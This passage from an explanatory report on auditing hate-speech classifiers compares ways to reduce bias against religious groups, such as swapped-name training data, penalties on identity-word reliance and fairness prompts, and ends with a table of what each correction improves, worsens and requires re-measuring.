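| Word lists | 0.00 | 0.25 |

All four methods removed the differences for harmless phrases but created them for toxic ones. The researchers suspect that unrealistic sentences taught the models something wrong. Some replacements were ungrammatical, and others, such as "coming out as young", made no sense.

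A simpler explanation is that the models became less likely to flag any text. On real posts, they correctly labelled 81% to 84% of acceptable posts, up from 72%, but about 80% of offensive posts, down from 91%. The original model may have treated religions equally in toxic phrases because it flagged nearly all of them. The new models missed some of these phrases, more often for some religions than for others.

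The study also had no control that added the same amount of data without swapped names, such as the random passages Dixon and colleagues used, so part of the improvement could come from having many more training posts. The researchers left Sikhs out of the list of terms because they considered them irrelevant to hate speech in the Netherlands, so the results do not cover them.

Wang and colleagues got somewhat better results in English. When they trained BERT on swapped comments about the three religions, the average change in score after a swap fell from 1.3 to 0.9 points, and the false negative disparity fell from 30.9 to 24.1. Accuracy fell by about one point. Balancing only the number of comments per religion doubled the false positive disparity, from 5.8 to 11.5, probably because the share of toxic comments still differed between religions.

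### Penalising reliance on the name

Another method discourages a model from relying on identity words during training. Developers first need an explanation method, which estimates how much each word contributed to a verdict. One simple version hides the word and measures how much the score changes. Wang and colleagues added this contribution to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + α × reliance on identity words

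A higher α makes the model rely less on the words, but may reduce its accuracy. For religion, the researchers report smaller differences between groups in accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate. Across religion, race and gender, most versions were about as accurate as the ordinary model.

This is encouraging, but the researchers chose α separately for each fairness metric. One version of the model might have similar false positive rates across groups and another similar false negative rates, but a platform has to choose a single version. The researchers also left out comments with slurs for the groups. A penalty on ordinary names for the groups would not by itself teach a model to recognise slurs or code words, so it mainly addresses over-flagging.

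Explanations were a poor way to choose the fairest of several models. Measuring how much the scores change after a swap on a small validation set was more reliable and usually took less computation.

The researchers tried instructing prompted models not to rely on stereotypes or biases about religion. On Civil Comments, this reduced the false positive disparity from 21.1 to 4.7 for Qwen3-4B, from 42.1 to 28.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 36.8 to 7.0 for Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy rose by three to eight points. But the false negative disparity grew for two of the three models, so an auditor would have to check whether the instruction also made them miss more hatred. These models are small and no longer new, but the instruction is easy to test on a current one.

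Asking a model to check its own verdicts for bias was much less useful. In a test on comments about race, Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its 4,000 verdicts as influenced by bias. Swapping the names changed the scores less in those 86 cases than in the others.

### What to measure again after a correction

A correction can change error rates it was not meant to affect, so an auditor should repeat the whole audit on the final system, including tests on posts from the site where it will run. Surana's ordinary model had an AUC of 0.940 on Civil Comments but 0.564 on HateXplain, so a correction that works on one corpus may be of little use on another.

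| Correction | What improved | What got worse | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one group | Fit to that group's hatred, compared with training on another group | Detection of hatred of other groups | Both error rates, including posts sent to the wrong classifier |
| Reweighting | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC for Christians; calibration; harmless comments with extreme scores | Missed hatred of each religion; false alarms at the removal threshold |
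| Group-robust training | BPSN AUC | Overall calibration; usefulness of confidence scores | Errors that remain after human review |
| Separate thresholds | Error gap for Christians, slightly | Error gap for Muslims | Both error rates on new posts |
| Human review of uncertain posts | Error rate on the remaining posts | Workload and waiting time | Share of each religion's posts sent to moderators; moderators' own errors |
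| Swapped sentences | Consistency on harmless phrases | In Dutch, consistency on toxic phrases and detection of offensive posts | Missed hatred of each religion in real posts |
| Penalty on identity words | Differences between religions | Accuracy, in some versions | All metrics on one final version; slurs and coded language |
| Fairness instruction in the prompt | False positive disparity; accuracy | False negative disparity in two of three models | Missed hatred of each religion |
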